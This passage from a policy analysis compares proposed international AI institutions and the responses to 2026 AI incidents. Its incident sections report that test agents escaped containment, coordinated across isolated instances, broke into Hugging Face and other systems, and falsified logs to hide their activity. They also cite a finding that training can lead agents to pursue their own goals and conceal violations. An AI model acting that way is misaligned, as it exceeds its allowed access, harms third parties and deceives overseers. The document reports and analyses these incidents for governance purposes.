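| Compute cap | 4 | 6 | Replaced by a substitute | December 2023, EU threshold agreed |
| National licence | 4 | 6 | Replaced by a substitute | January 2026, California's SB 53 in force |
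| Advanced AI Governance Organization | 3 | 7 | Replaced by a substitute | October 2023, G7 code |
| IAEA for AI | 3 | 5 | Replaced by a substitute | November 2023, British testing institute |
| AI Safety Project | 3 | 5 | Replaced by a substitute | July 2025, Alignment Project |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | 2 | 5 | Replaced by a substitute | July 2026, UN capacity network |
| Certification of countries | 0 | 0 | Unadopted | None |
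| MAGIC | 0 | 0 | Unadopted | None |
| Pause letter | 0 | 0 | Unadopted | None |

The scores for the IAEA for AI come from the testing institutes and company pledges. China's new organisation, the other candidate, scored 2 and 4. The Council of Europe's convention has no row because work on it began before 2023, but it is a useful comparison because it is the only AI treaty that governments negotiated in this period.

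The first testing institutes, the G7 code and the EU's compute threshold date from the same three months of 2023 as the Safety Report, so the panel had no head start. Assessment moved ahead later, when the UN General Assembly gave it a mandate, while the institutes and the G7 code gained no powers over companies.

### Six explanations

A scientific panel takes almost no authority away from governments. The UN resolution doesn't oblige any country to change a law, admit an inspector or accept a finding. Governments' reluctance to give up authority also helps explain why they founded national safety institutes but not a joint safety laboratory, although the two would do similar work and both need access to companies' models. Britain could set up its institute quickly because it alone controlled the staff and budget, whereas several governments would have had to agree on those things for a laboratory.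 The EU's AI Act doesn't fit this explanation, because 27 governments gave the European Commission power over AI developers, a larger transfer of authority than a laboratory would need. However, the Commission already regulated many of their industries.

A pause treaty would be harder to verify than the Council of Europe's convention. Countries that join the convention will report on themselves to a conference that has no inspectors. Under a pause treaty, governments would have to detect secret training runs in other countries, and many of the tools for that are not ready. The convention also differs in that it dealt with familiar rights and exempted the most sensitive activities. The difficulty of verification also doesn't explain why governments have not created the UN's proposed $3 billion fund for poorer countries, which needs no inspectors.

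The fund is a better comparison for the panel. The UN's High-level Advisory Body recommended both in September 2024, and Guterres supported both. Neither needs inspectors or a visible disaster, so the obvious remaining difference is money. Three governments and a foundation could pay for the panel, but the fund needs billions. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar who was the Advisory Body's principal researcher, writes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) that when the UN discussed new AI institutions in 2024 there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious.

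American and Chinese consent mattered less for the panel than for a compute cap. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members although the United States voted against them, but a cap would achieve little without both countries. In September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to a new dialogue that would meet by November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that, according to the US treasury secretary, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from their talks included this, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

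However, Europe could have built its own laboratory without asking either country, and it launched RAISE instead. The Council of Europe's convention can also take effect without either country, but governments have been slow to ratify it.

Having a sponsor with a deadline clearly helped the Safety Report. Sunak needed results for his summit, and Bengio's team published each edition shortly before the next summit. The UN panel also had a deadline, and all 193 member states received its first report the week before the Global Dialogue opened (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). The pause letter set a deadline without government backing, and the proposed IAEA for AI had no deadline, although Guterres supported it.

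The Seoul commitments had a sponsor and a deadline, yet several companies did not publish their safety frameworks in time. A deadline probably works best when the sponsor can do the job itself. Britain could pay scientists to write a report, but the companies had to write their own frameworks. Some sponsors have since left out deadlines. In November 2026 President Macron persuaded seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to sign a text supporting independent assessments and better incident reports. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

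A ready template is the weakest of the six explanations, because other proposals had templates too. Supporters of an inspectorate could copy the IAEA's statute and supporters of a laboratory could copy CERN's convention, just as supporters of a panel could copy the IPCC. Miotti had a draft treaty for a compute cap. The General Assembly dropped the IPCC's best-known feature, approval by governments, and negotiated its own terms. The explanation fits the Council of Europe's convention better, because its negotiators had a draft by January 2023. But they also had an official instruction to negotiate, which Miotti did not, and that may have mattered more than the draft.

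The last explanation is that AI had not yet done the kind of harm that would justify an agency, which is a reason the Advisory Body gave for not recommending one. Governments can set up a scientific panel because they are unsure about a danger, but they need to be more certain of it to send inspectors into companies. The lack of harm doesn't explain why they built no joint laboratory, since CERN's founders were not responding to an accident.

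Events in 2026 began to test the point about harm. In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do. No agency had followed by December, but five months is much too short a time to found one.

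### Is it too early to call the proposals stalled?

Eisenhower proposed the IAEA on 8 December 1953. According to the IAEA's *History*, 81 countries unanimously approved its statute in October 1956, and it was established on 29 July 1957. According to CERN, the French physicist Louis de Broglie made the first official proposal for a European laboratory at a conference in Lausanne on 9 December 1949. Twelve countries signed CERN's convention in 1953, and the organisation began on 29 September 1954, after France and Germany had ratified the convention (CERN's *The European Organization for Nuclear Research is born*).

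The IPCC's starting point is less exact. Warrilow (2017) traces it to a 1985 scientific conference in Villach, Austria, that called for periodic assessments of climate science. The World Meteorological Organization's executive council asked for an intergovernmental body in May 1987, and the panel was established in 1988.

| Institution or proposal | First call | Founding | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
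| IAEA | December 1953 | July 1957 | 3 years 8 months |
| CERN | December 1949 | September 1954 | 4 years 10 months |
| IPCC | 1985 | 1988 | About 3 years |
| UN scientific panel on AI | August 2023 | August 2025 | 2 years |
| UN capacity network | September 2024 | July 2026 | 1 year 10 months |
| China's World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2025 | July 2026, signing only | Just under 1 year |
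| IAEA for AI | May 2023 | None | 3 years 6 months so far |
| CERN for AI, 2023 calls | 2023 | None | More than 3 years so far |
| Compute cap treaty | March 2023 | None | 3 years 8 months so far |

The three AI bodies that governments founded took less time to set up than any of the older institutions. The proposed IAEA for AI is not yet late by that standard, because it would be founded in January 2027 if it took as long as the IAEA did. The laboratory proposed in 2023 would be founded in 2028 if it took as long as CERN.

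But the older institutions were further along at the same age. The IAEA's statute was approved less than three years after Eisenhower's speech. The same interval after OpenAI's post ended in April 2026, and governments had not started negotiating an AI agency by then. CERN had a resolution from an intergovernmental meeting after two years and a signed convention after about three and a half.

These comparisons also depend on when one starts counting. The IAEA took 11 years if counted from the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy, and the UN's AI panel took seven if counted from the Franco-Canadian plan of 2018. All three older institutions are successes, and proposals that were never adopted, such as the 1946 plan, have no end date to include in an average.

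Founding an agency also doesn't give it much power. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) point out in *Global AI governance* that the IAEA gained substantial powers only after governments concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, more than 14 years after Eisenhower's speech. On the same schedule, an AI inspectorate would gain such powers around 2038. That pace would be normal for an international agency but probably far too slow for AI, since the leading models change every year.

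It is therefore premature to call a joint laboratory stalled, and arguably an inspectorate too. The word is fair for the pause letter, whose requested six months ended in 2023, and for a compute cap, which governments have never negotiated. Two scheduled meetings don't change that, because neither can make rules. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes an informal General Assembly meeting on 15 December 2026 as a way to build political support before the next Global Dialogue in May 2027.

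### Barriers between states and inside institutions

Roberts and colleagues, writing in spring 2024, expected most of the ambitious proposals to fail, partly because of what they call first-order problems. No authority stands above states, so governments cannot be sure that others will keep their promises. AI makes this worse because governments see it as a source of wealth and military strength. When the Security Council debated AI in July 2023, a Chinese delegate said that American limits on chip exports were damaging the prospects for cooperation.

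The international organisations that are supposed to reduce this mistrust have problems of their own. Many more countries take part than when states founded the older bodies after the Second World War, the problems have become more complicated, and new organisations often overlap with old ones. For example, four bodies were working on AI standards, which lets companies choose the one that suits them. Formal agreements also often have little effect. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to apply the policy tools it suggested.

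Roberts and colleagues thought an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks, because few places can develop advanced AI. But the three disagreed about how to regulate AI. The EU preferred new laws, the United States a lighter approach, and China a mixture of industry self-discipline and targeted rules.

One paper argued that an IAEA for AI was unworkable because it would need unprecedented powers, including access to private companies' work. It considered a scientific panel more realistic but still difficult, since the IPCC had built on decades of cooperation between climate scientists. It favored strengthening existing bodies and suggested that the OECD provide expert advice for the time being, perhaps at the G20's request.

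They were right about the inspectorate and about slow ratification of the Council of Europe's convention. They were too pessimistic about the panel, which the General Assembly created the following year. The lack of earlier cooperation mattered less than they expected, partly because governments had already seen the Safety Report. The climate panel also had a smaller forerunner. *Origin and Design* (2022), a critical history of the IPCC's founding, describes a group of six experts, set up in 1986, that the United States thought lacked the necessary status. American officials then pushed for a body whose members were governments, probably in part to keep control of it.

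The IPCC therefore needed American support in a way that the AI panel did not.

These barriers made every proposal difficult, but they explain less well why some did better than others, because rivalry between the United States and China and the UN's slow procedures also affected the panel. The remaining difference must come from how much each proposal required of governments.

### Does major change need a crisis?

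Chesterman gives a harsher explanation in the October 2026 essay, a review of a book by Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote the 2023 survey of proposed institutions. He argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the IAEA followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Climate change shows how hard it is to act on a danger that grows slowly, even with fairly clear scientific agreement. AI is developing quickly, and there is no such agreement about it.

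He accepts that action is sometimes swift, citing the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. The IAEA is also a less clear example of a crisis producing an agency than it seems. It opened 12 years after Hiroshima, and the first plan for international control failed within a few years of the bombing, when memories were freshest. A crisis may be necessary for an agency, but it evidently doesn't determine when governments will agree or on what.

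The UN's AI panel doesn't really contradict Chesterman's claim, because he is writing about major change and adding a panel of 40 advisers is a modest change. But limiting the claim to major change makes it hard to test, since a defender could dismiss as minor any institution founded without a crisis.

Chesterman also argues that although states still control markets, chips and infrastructure, a few companies decide what to build, how safely to build it and when to release it. In the Global Digital Compact, governments committed themselves to making their digital laws comply with international law by 2030, but they only "call on" technology companies to respect human rights. This argument fits the table well, because the panel needs nothing from the leading AI companies, while an inspectorate or a joint safety laboratory would need access to their models. The EU's AI Act shows that governments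 can bind companies when they choose to, so the companies' power is an obstacle that some governments have partly overcome.

### Did advocates ask for rules too early?

Chesterman's argument implies that campaigners in 2023 could not have won an agency whatever they did. Leicht argues that they could have used the opportunity better by concentrating on building, funding and protecting the AI safety institutes, instead of pushing for binding rules so early. Few industries organise against a new testing body, because it doesn't yet impose anything on them. Its staff gain expertise and a reputation, and their advice carries weight when the risks become more concrete and another opportunity arises.

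The institutes' record since he wrote in December 2024 partly supports him. The British and American institutes continued under new names, and the American one survived a change of president, although Biden's executive order did not. They also found faults in models. But their credibility has not so far given them the power to insist on access, as the interruption of Britain's testing in 2026 showed.

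Leicht also expected the failed campaign for SB 1047, a Californian bill, to strengthen opposition to later bills. But by January 2026 California had a frontier AI law in force, SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. The opposition may have weakened it, or the earlier fight may have prepared legislators to accept a milder bill. It is impossible to know what would have happened if campaigners had waited.

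He admits that his advice depends on risks growing gradually, because after a sudden jump there might be no later opportunity to act. So far, the incidents of 2026 are consistent with gradual growth. Biometric Update notes that they happened during testing, before the systems reached customers. But the UN's scientific panel warned that stopping one incident does not guarantee control over more capable agents, so a series of small accidents doesn't rule out a sudden large one.

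### What so few cases cannot separate

The next table applies the six explanations to five proposals. "Yes" means that the condition mostly held, which is sometimes a matter of judgement.

| Condition | Scientific panel | European laboratory | Joint safety laboratory | Inspectorate | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost to sovereignty | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Works without verification | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
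| Works without American and Chinese consent | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Has a sponsor with a deadline | Yes | Sponsor only | No | No | No |
| Has a text or template | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Makes sense before any visible harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A template was available in every case, so templates cannot explain why the results differ. Sovereignty, verification and visible harm follow exactly the same pattern across these cases, and American and Chinese consent nearly does. The first three coincide because a body that restricts companies takes authority from governments, needs a way to detect violations, and needs a serious danger to justify it. These cases are not enough to tell which of the three matters most, or whether they are one explanation.

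Having a sponsor with a deadline is the only condition that the panel met and the other four proposals did not. One success is too little evidence to show that this was decisive, especially as the panel was also cheap and needed nothing from the companies. The two proposed laboratories asked states to give up little sovereignty and needed no verification, but they were not adopted, so those conditions were not enough.

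At the Bridgetown summit on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risk within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Their response may show whether they will accept the kind of oversight they have so far avoided. But his term ends in December, 11 months before the deadline, and the request will lose its sponsor unless his successor takes it up.

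## What happened to the unadopted proposals in 2026

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March 2026 Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, advised governments to prepare for an AI crisis by keeping proposals they had ignored ready for later use. Four months later, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and supporters of international rules had a chance to use whatever they had prepared.

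### How to keep a proposal ready

Wilkinson and colleagues think binding international rules for AI are close to impossible in normal times, because the United States and China put national advantage first and companies know far more about AI than governments do. A crisis could weaken these obstacles for a short time. Governments would then be too rushed to negotiate from scratch, so the paper recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements, which need three things:

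1. A fixed core. States settle the agreement's scope, main obligations and wording in advance, and agree in general terms on how to handle compliance.
2. Modular parts. Governments can choose the parts that fit the crisis and amend them later.
3. Enforcement routes that already exist. Governments use established bodies and procedures, either alone or alongside new ones.

Governments could also agree on "red lines", such as the use of AI to design biological weapons, and start certain procedures when someone crosses one. Some preparation would not need a treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI.

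The paper's example is hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a group of cooling gases. The United States led the drafting of an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, to phase them down. The draft was ready years before governments reached agreement in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016.

The example supports keeping a text ready, but an AI agreement would start from a weaker position. The HFC draft had a powerful government as its sponsor and amended a treaty that countries had already joined. Kigali also followed a gradual political change, not a crisis. A history of successful drafts also leaves out the drafts that nobody used.

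The advice is also unclear about enforcement. Wilkinson and colleagues want states to agree on enforcement in general terms while drafting, but to leave the difficult questions about it and about sovereignty until later. Those questions stopped most of the 2023 proposals, so a draft that postpones them may be much less ready than it looks.

### How ready the 2023 proposals were

Governments had adopted no part of ten of the twelve scored proposals. The table grades these ten as they stood in early July 2026, just before the breach. A trigger is a stated event or threshold that would bring a proposal into use.

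- A: everything the proposal needs, including a full text and a government sponsor.
- B: a full text and some means of verification, but no sponsor.
- C: a design detailed enough for officials to begin drafting.
- D: an aim with few details.

| Proposal | Drafted text | Trigger | Means of verification | State sponsor | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Yes, from 2023 and 2025 | Partly: a computing threshold, but no event that would start talks | Partly: works best at large declared sites | No | B |
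| IAEA for AI | Partly: the 2025 draft covers inspection | Partly: UN advisers mentioned "more serious" risks without defining them | Partly: testing, with companies' consent | No | C |
| Certification of countries | Partly: a design with sample licences | Partly: a computing threshold | Partly: audits copied from aviation | No | C |
| MAGIC | Partly: an outline, and a related draft in plain English | No | Partly: as for the cap | No | C |
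| National licence | Partly: a Senate framework | Partly: a capability level that nobody specified | Partly: national testing institutes | Partly: two US senators | C |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Partly: the G7 code, but no founding text | No | No | Partly: the G7, for the code only | C |
| European AI laboratory | Partly: a design with costs | Not needed | Not needed | Partly: the European Commission chose a network instead | C |
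| AI Safety Project | Partly: a design | Not needed | Not needed | No | C |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Partly: a design | Not needed | Not needed | No | C |
| Pause letter | No | Partly: "more powerful than GPT-4" | No | No | D |

The grades are rough, and another rater might move a proposal up or down one grade. But no proposal comes close to an A, mainly because no national government had offered to sponsor any of them.

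The compute cap was the most ready of the unadopted proposals, but also among those governments wanted least. It does not fully meet Chatham House's first requirement, because researchers settled the core of the text and no states had agreed to it. It comes closer to meeting the second, because governments could carry out the early stages of the 2025 draft on their own.

Proposals also came from outside the Western debate. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led a World Internet Conference programme that proposed a framework centred on the UN in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Contributors included staff of Alibaba and Tencent and academics from Britain, Germany and Russia. The programme made recommendations but did not produce a text that states could sign.

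The table has no row for a body that deals with AI accidents, because Maas and Villalobos found only two such proposals in 2023. This was the gap that mattered most in 2026.

### The incidents

Between 11 and 13 July, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's August report on the incident.

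METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

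On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The published accounts describe no deaths or large economic losses.

Hugging Face told the public about the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, a problem that an inspectorate might not have solved. A duty to report incidents would not have helped during those four days, because OpenAI had not yet noticed its agents' role. A shared register might have helped the two companies connect their evidence sooner.

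### What people asked for afterwards

The table pairs the main responses with the closest proposals from 2023. It leaves out President Trump's White House Accord because the accord relied on companies' own promises.

| Response in 2026 | What its backers wanted | Closest idea from 2023 | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* and Amodei's September essay | Slower development and stricter safety measures | Pause letter | People inside the leading companies now made the request |
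| US-China dialogue, 25 September | Talks about risks, and a channel for reporting incidents | A body for AI emergencies | Two governments dealt with each other directly, without a new organisation |
| Scientists' letter, 13 October | An international body for containment standards and incident reports | IAEA for AI | The signatories could point to real breaches and wanted a narrower body |
| Paris Call for AI Security, November | Independent assessments and better incident reports | Certification of countries | Leaders and companies signed principles, but nobody certifies anyone |
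| Bridgetown summit, 23 November | A multilateral risk framework within a year, with independent oversight and incident reports across borders | IAEA for AI, Advanced AI Governance Organization | Countries would keep their own rules and make them compatible |

Four of the five responses involve reporting incidents, which was a minor part of the 2023 proposals. None includes a compute cap, the 2023 proposal with the most complete text. The people who responded to the breaches mostly wanted less from governments than the 2023 campaigners had wanted, even though harm had now occurred.

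The calls to slow down most resembled the pause letter. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Altman and Elon Musk also called for slower development, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg favoured continued rapid investment, according to the Romanian Mediafax account *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Amodei's proposal depends on rivals and governments acting together, which they had not done. Anthropic decided on its own to pause releases in late November.

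### The dialogue between the United States and China

Trump and Xi agreed on the dialogue during Xi's visit to Washington in September. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the White House text gave no starting date for the incident channel. The text also did not define which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and would probably need to employ technical staff. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expected the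 governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

The Hugging Face breach would probably count under Triolo's trigger if it had affected China, but not under Chan's. A low threshold would make the channel useful as an early warning but would require each government to reveal more about its companies' failures. Triolo said the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

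The two governments also wanted different things from the talks. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* quotes a Chinese spokesman who called the dialogue an "important pathway" and wanted the UN to have a central role in governing AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, suggested discussing uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

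By 11 November, Bessent was saying that the two governments had established the dialogue and were setting up the channel. He also expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they announced no major breakthrough. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump rejected global AI rules that day, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump's opposition prevents most of the 2023 proposals from being adopted while he is in office, but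 two governments can still make an arrangement between themselves.

Chips remained a source of conflict. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to develop its own.

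This weakens Belfield's plan to offer chips to countries that regulate AI well. The United States was withholding chips without attaching any safety conditions, and China seemed less interested in the chips still on offer. Bessent has a reason to make American restrictions look successful, so his account of Chinese demand warrants some caution.

The channel resembles two earlier recommendations by researchers. Wilkinson and colleagues recommended emergency back-channels modelled on the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis, and the 2025 draft treaty included secure communication among its early stages. There is no evidence that either text influenced the two governments. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought that the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed.

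### The scientists' letter

About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, published their letter on 13 October, calling for an international body to set containment standards (rules for keeping AI models inside their test environments) and keep a register of serious security incidents. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, writes that companies would have to report every containment failure and that the body would eventually publish the reports.

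CNA adds that the signatories wanted developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They said that organisations testing models with hacking abilities should adopt strict containment immediately, without waiting for a treaty.

This body would do much less than the inspectorate that OpenAI's founders described in 2023. Accounts of the letter mention no licences, computing thresholds or power to limit a model's release. The narrower request is easier to defend because the signatories could name the failures their standards were meant to prevent. The proposed body is closer to the AI observatory, with its database of incidents, that Geoff Mulgan and others proposed in 2023.

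The proposal may have found a state sponsor. A few weeks earlier, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested an international "technology stability board", though only as an idea. It would go further than the letter, regulating the testing, evaluation and release of models and including a way to report incidents. The EU was less interested in a new body. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems, but the Act's duty to report incidents applies only within the EU's jurisdiction.

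### Paris and Bridgetown

President Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security. The news agency dpa-AFX reports that he wanted to make access to markets conditional on agreement to the call's principles. This is much like the import ban that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023, but Macron's version has no auditors to decide which countries or companies have complied.

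The UN and Barbados co-hosted the Bridgetown summit, which had more than 250 participants. They did not intend to produce a treaty or binding rules. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the final declaration as a political call without firm funding. Guterres wanted a framework that combined safety tests, standards and transparency, with independent checks of advanced models and reports of serious incidents across borders. He also wanted countries to learn from near misses, according to Xinhua.

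He wanted each country to have its own approach and the framework to make these approaches compatible, rather than a single set of rules for everyone. This is easier to accept than the inspectorate he had found interesting in 2023, but independent checks raise the same question of who may see a company's models.

Guterres supported his request with the first report of the UN's scientific panel. Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations* quotes him as saying that it showed guardrails "trailing capabilities". The panel, the one institution that governments had adopted, was now providing evidence for an unadopted proposal, as supporters of a panel had hoped. The evidence had not yet persuaded the governments that mattered most.

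Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted the right to switch off a system she had bought to be a condition of the purchase, and wanted an AI company to pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. These requests have no obvious precedent in the 2023 proposals. A buyer can write both terms into a contract without waiting for a treaty. A small country has little bargaining power alone, but a group of countries buying together might get such terms.

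By late November it was unclear who would formally support the Bridgetown call, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres said he would recommend the subject to his successor. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that continuing his AI initiatives will be an important task for the next Secretary-General.

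### Four conditions for lasting change

Wilkinson and colleagues studied three earlier crises and concluded that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when the problem is clear, the harm affects all the major powers about equally, people already trust the relevant experts, and mechanisms for cooperation exist. The last column applies these conditions to the AI incidents.

| Condition | Financial crisis, 2008 | WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | COVID-19 | AI incidents, 2026 |
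|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear problem | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Harm shared by the major powers | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Trusted expertise | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Existing mechanisms | Yes | Within countries, but not between them | Weak | Partly |
| Result | Financial Stability Board and stricter bank rules | Stronger national cyber authorities, little international change | A Pandemic Agreement with large gaps | A planned US-China channel and several requests |

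People agree on most of the facts of the AI incidents but disagree about what they mean. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October letter. According to CNA, he argues that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks.

Good evidence supports his view. The agents escaped from badly isolated test environments, and better isolation might have stopped them. METR's finding about their motive also suggests something less dramatic than a machine rebellion. But weak isolation doesn't explain why hundreds of agents joined an attack and hid it. The UN's scientific panel traced such behaviour partly to training methods, so better test environments would not fix the whole problem.

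The disagreement matters less for the October letter than it seems, because containment standards and a register of failures are sensible responses to engineering failures. LeCun's argument is mainly a reason to reject a compute cap or a pause. WannaCry was also an engineering failure, yet Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks afterwards. The attack infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations, including parts of Britain's health service, had not installed it.

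The second condition is the furthest from being met. The best-known incidents involved American companies' models, and no Chinese victim is named in the accounts. A Chinese official could reasonably see them as an American problem. Bessent, meanwhile, spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Each government can therefore blame the other's technology. In 2008, by contrast, banks failed in all the major economies at once, so leaders had a strong reason to act together.

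Because the incidents were cyberattacks, governments could get expertise from cybersecurity specialists, whom they already listen to. But the companies hold most of the evidence, as METR found during its visits to OpenAI. Britain's AI Security Institute could have helped other governments understand the breaches, but it had no formal role in an emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues had recommended giving such institutes a formal emergency role.

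The existing mechanisms are also unevenly distributed. According to Mediafax, a UN official told the press around the time of the Bridgetown summit that rich countries have about 500 teams for responding to such incidents and the poorest have six. The organisations that took up AI after 2023 collect reports, hold meetings and publish assessments, but none coordinates an emergency response.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested how ready governments might be for AI crises involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI or the concentration of power. For each threat, they wrote scenarios that differed in features such as whether someone caused the harm on purpose. They then rated government capabilities against the scenarios, including whether each capability would be available in time.

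Joint international action and mobilising institutions ranked highest under nearly every way of setting priorities. But when the researchers counted only measures that would decisively end a crisis, containing deployed AI systems ranked highest and mobilising institutions scored almost zero. A channel or register may therefore be useful in most crises without ending any of them.

The researchers also found that existing institutions could handle some cyber and biological scenarios without special preparation, but were much less ready for a loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated, so one gap could make the whole response fail. The Hugging Face breach was both a cyberattack and a loss of control, which may be why governments had some of the right people but no plan. The researchers rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings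 each, and say their rankings are tentative.

Wilkinson and colleagues drew the four conditions from a few cases they selected. In their account of 2008, they also list concentrated authority as a reason for success, but they replace it with trusted expertise in the general list. The conditions are more useful for identifying what is missing than for predicting what will happen. In 2026 the most important missing condition was shared harm. Supporters of a treaty can't create shared harm by drafting one, and they would not want a larger accident to cause it.
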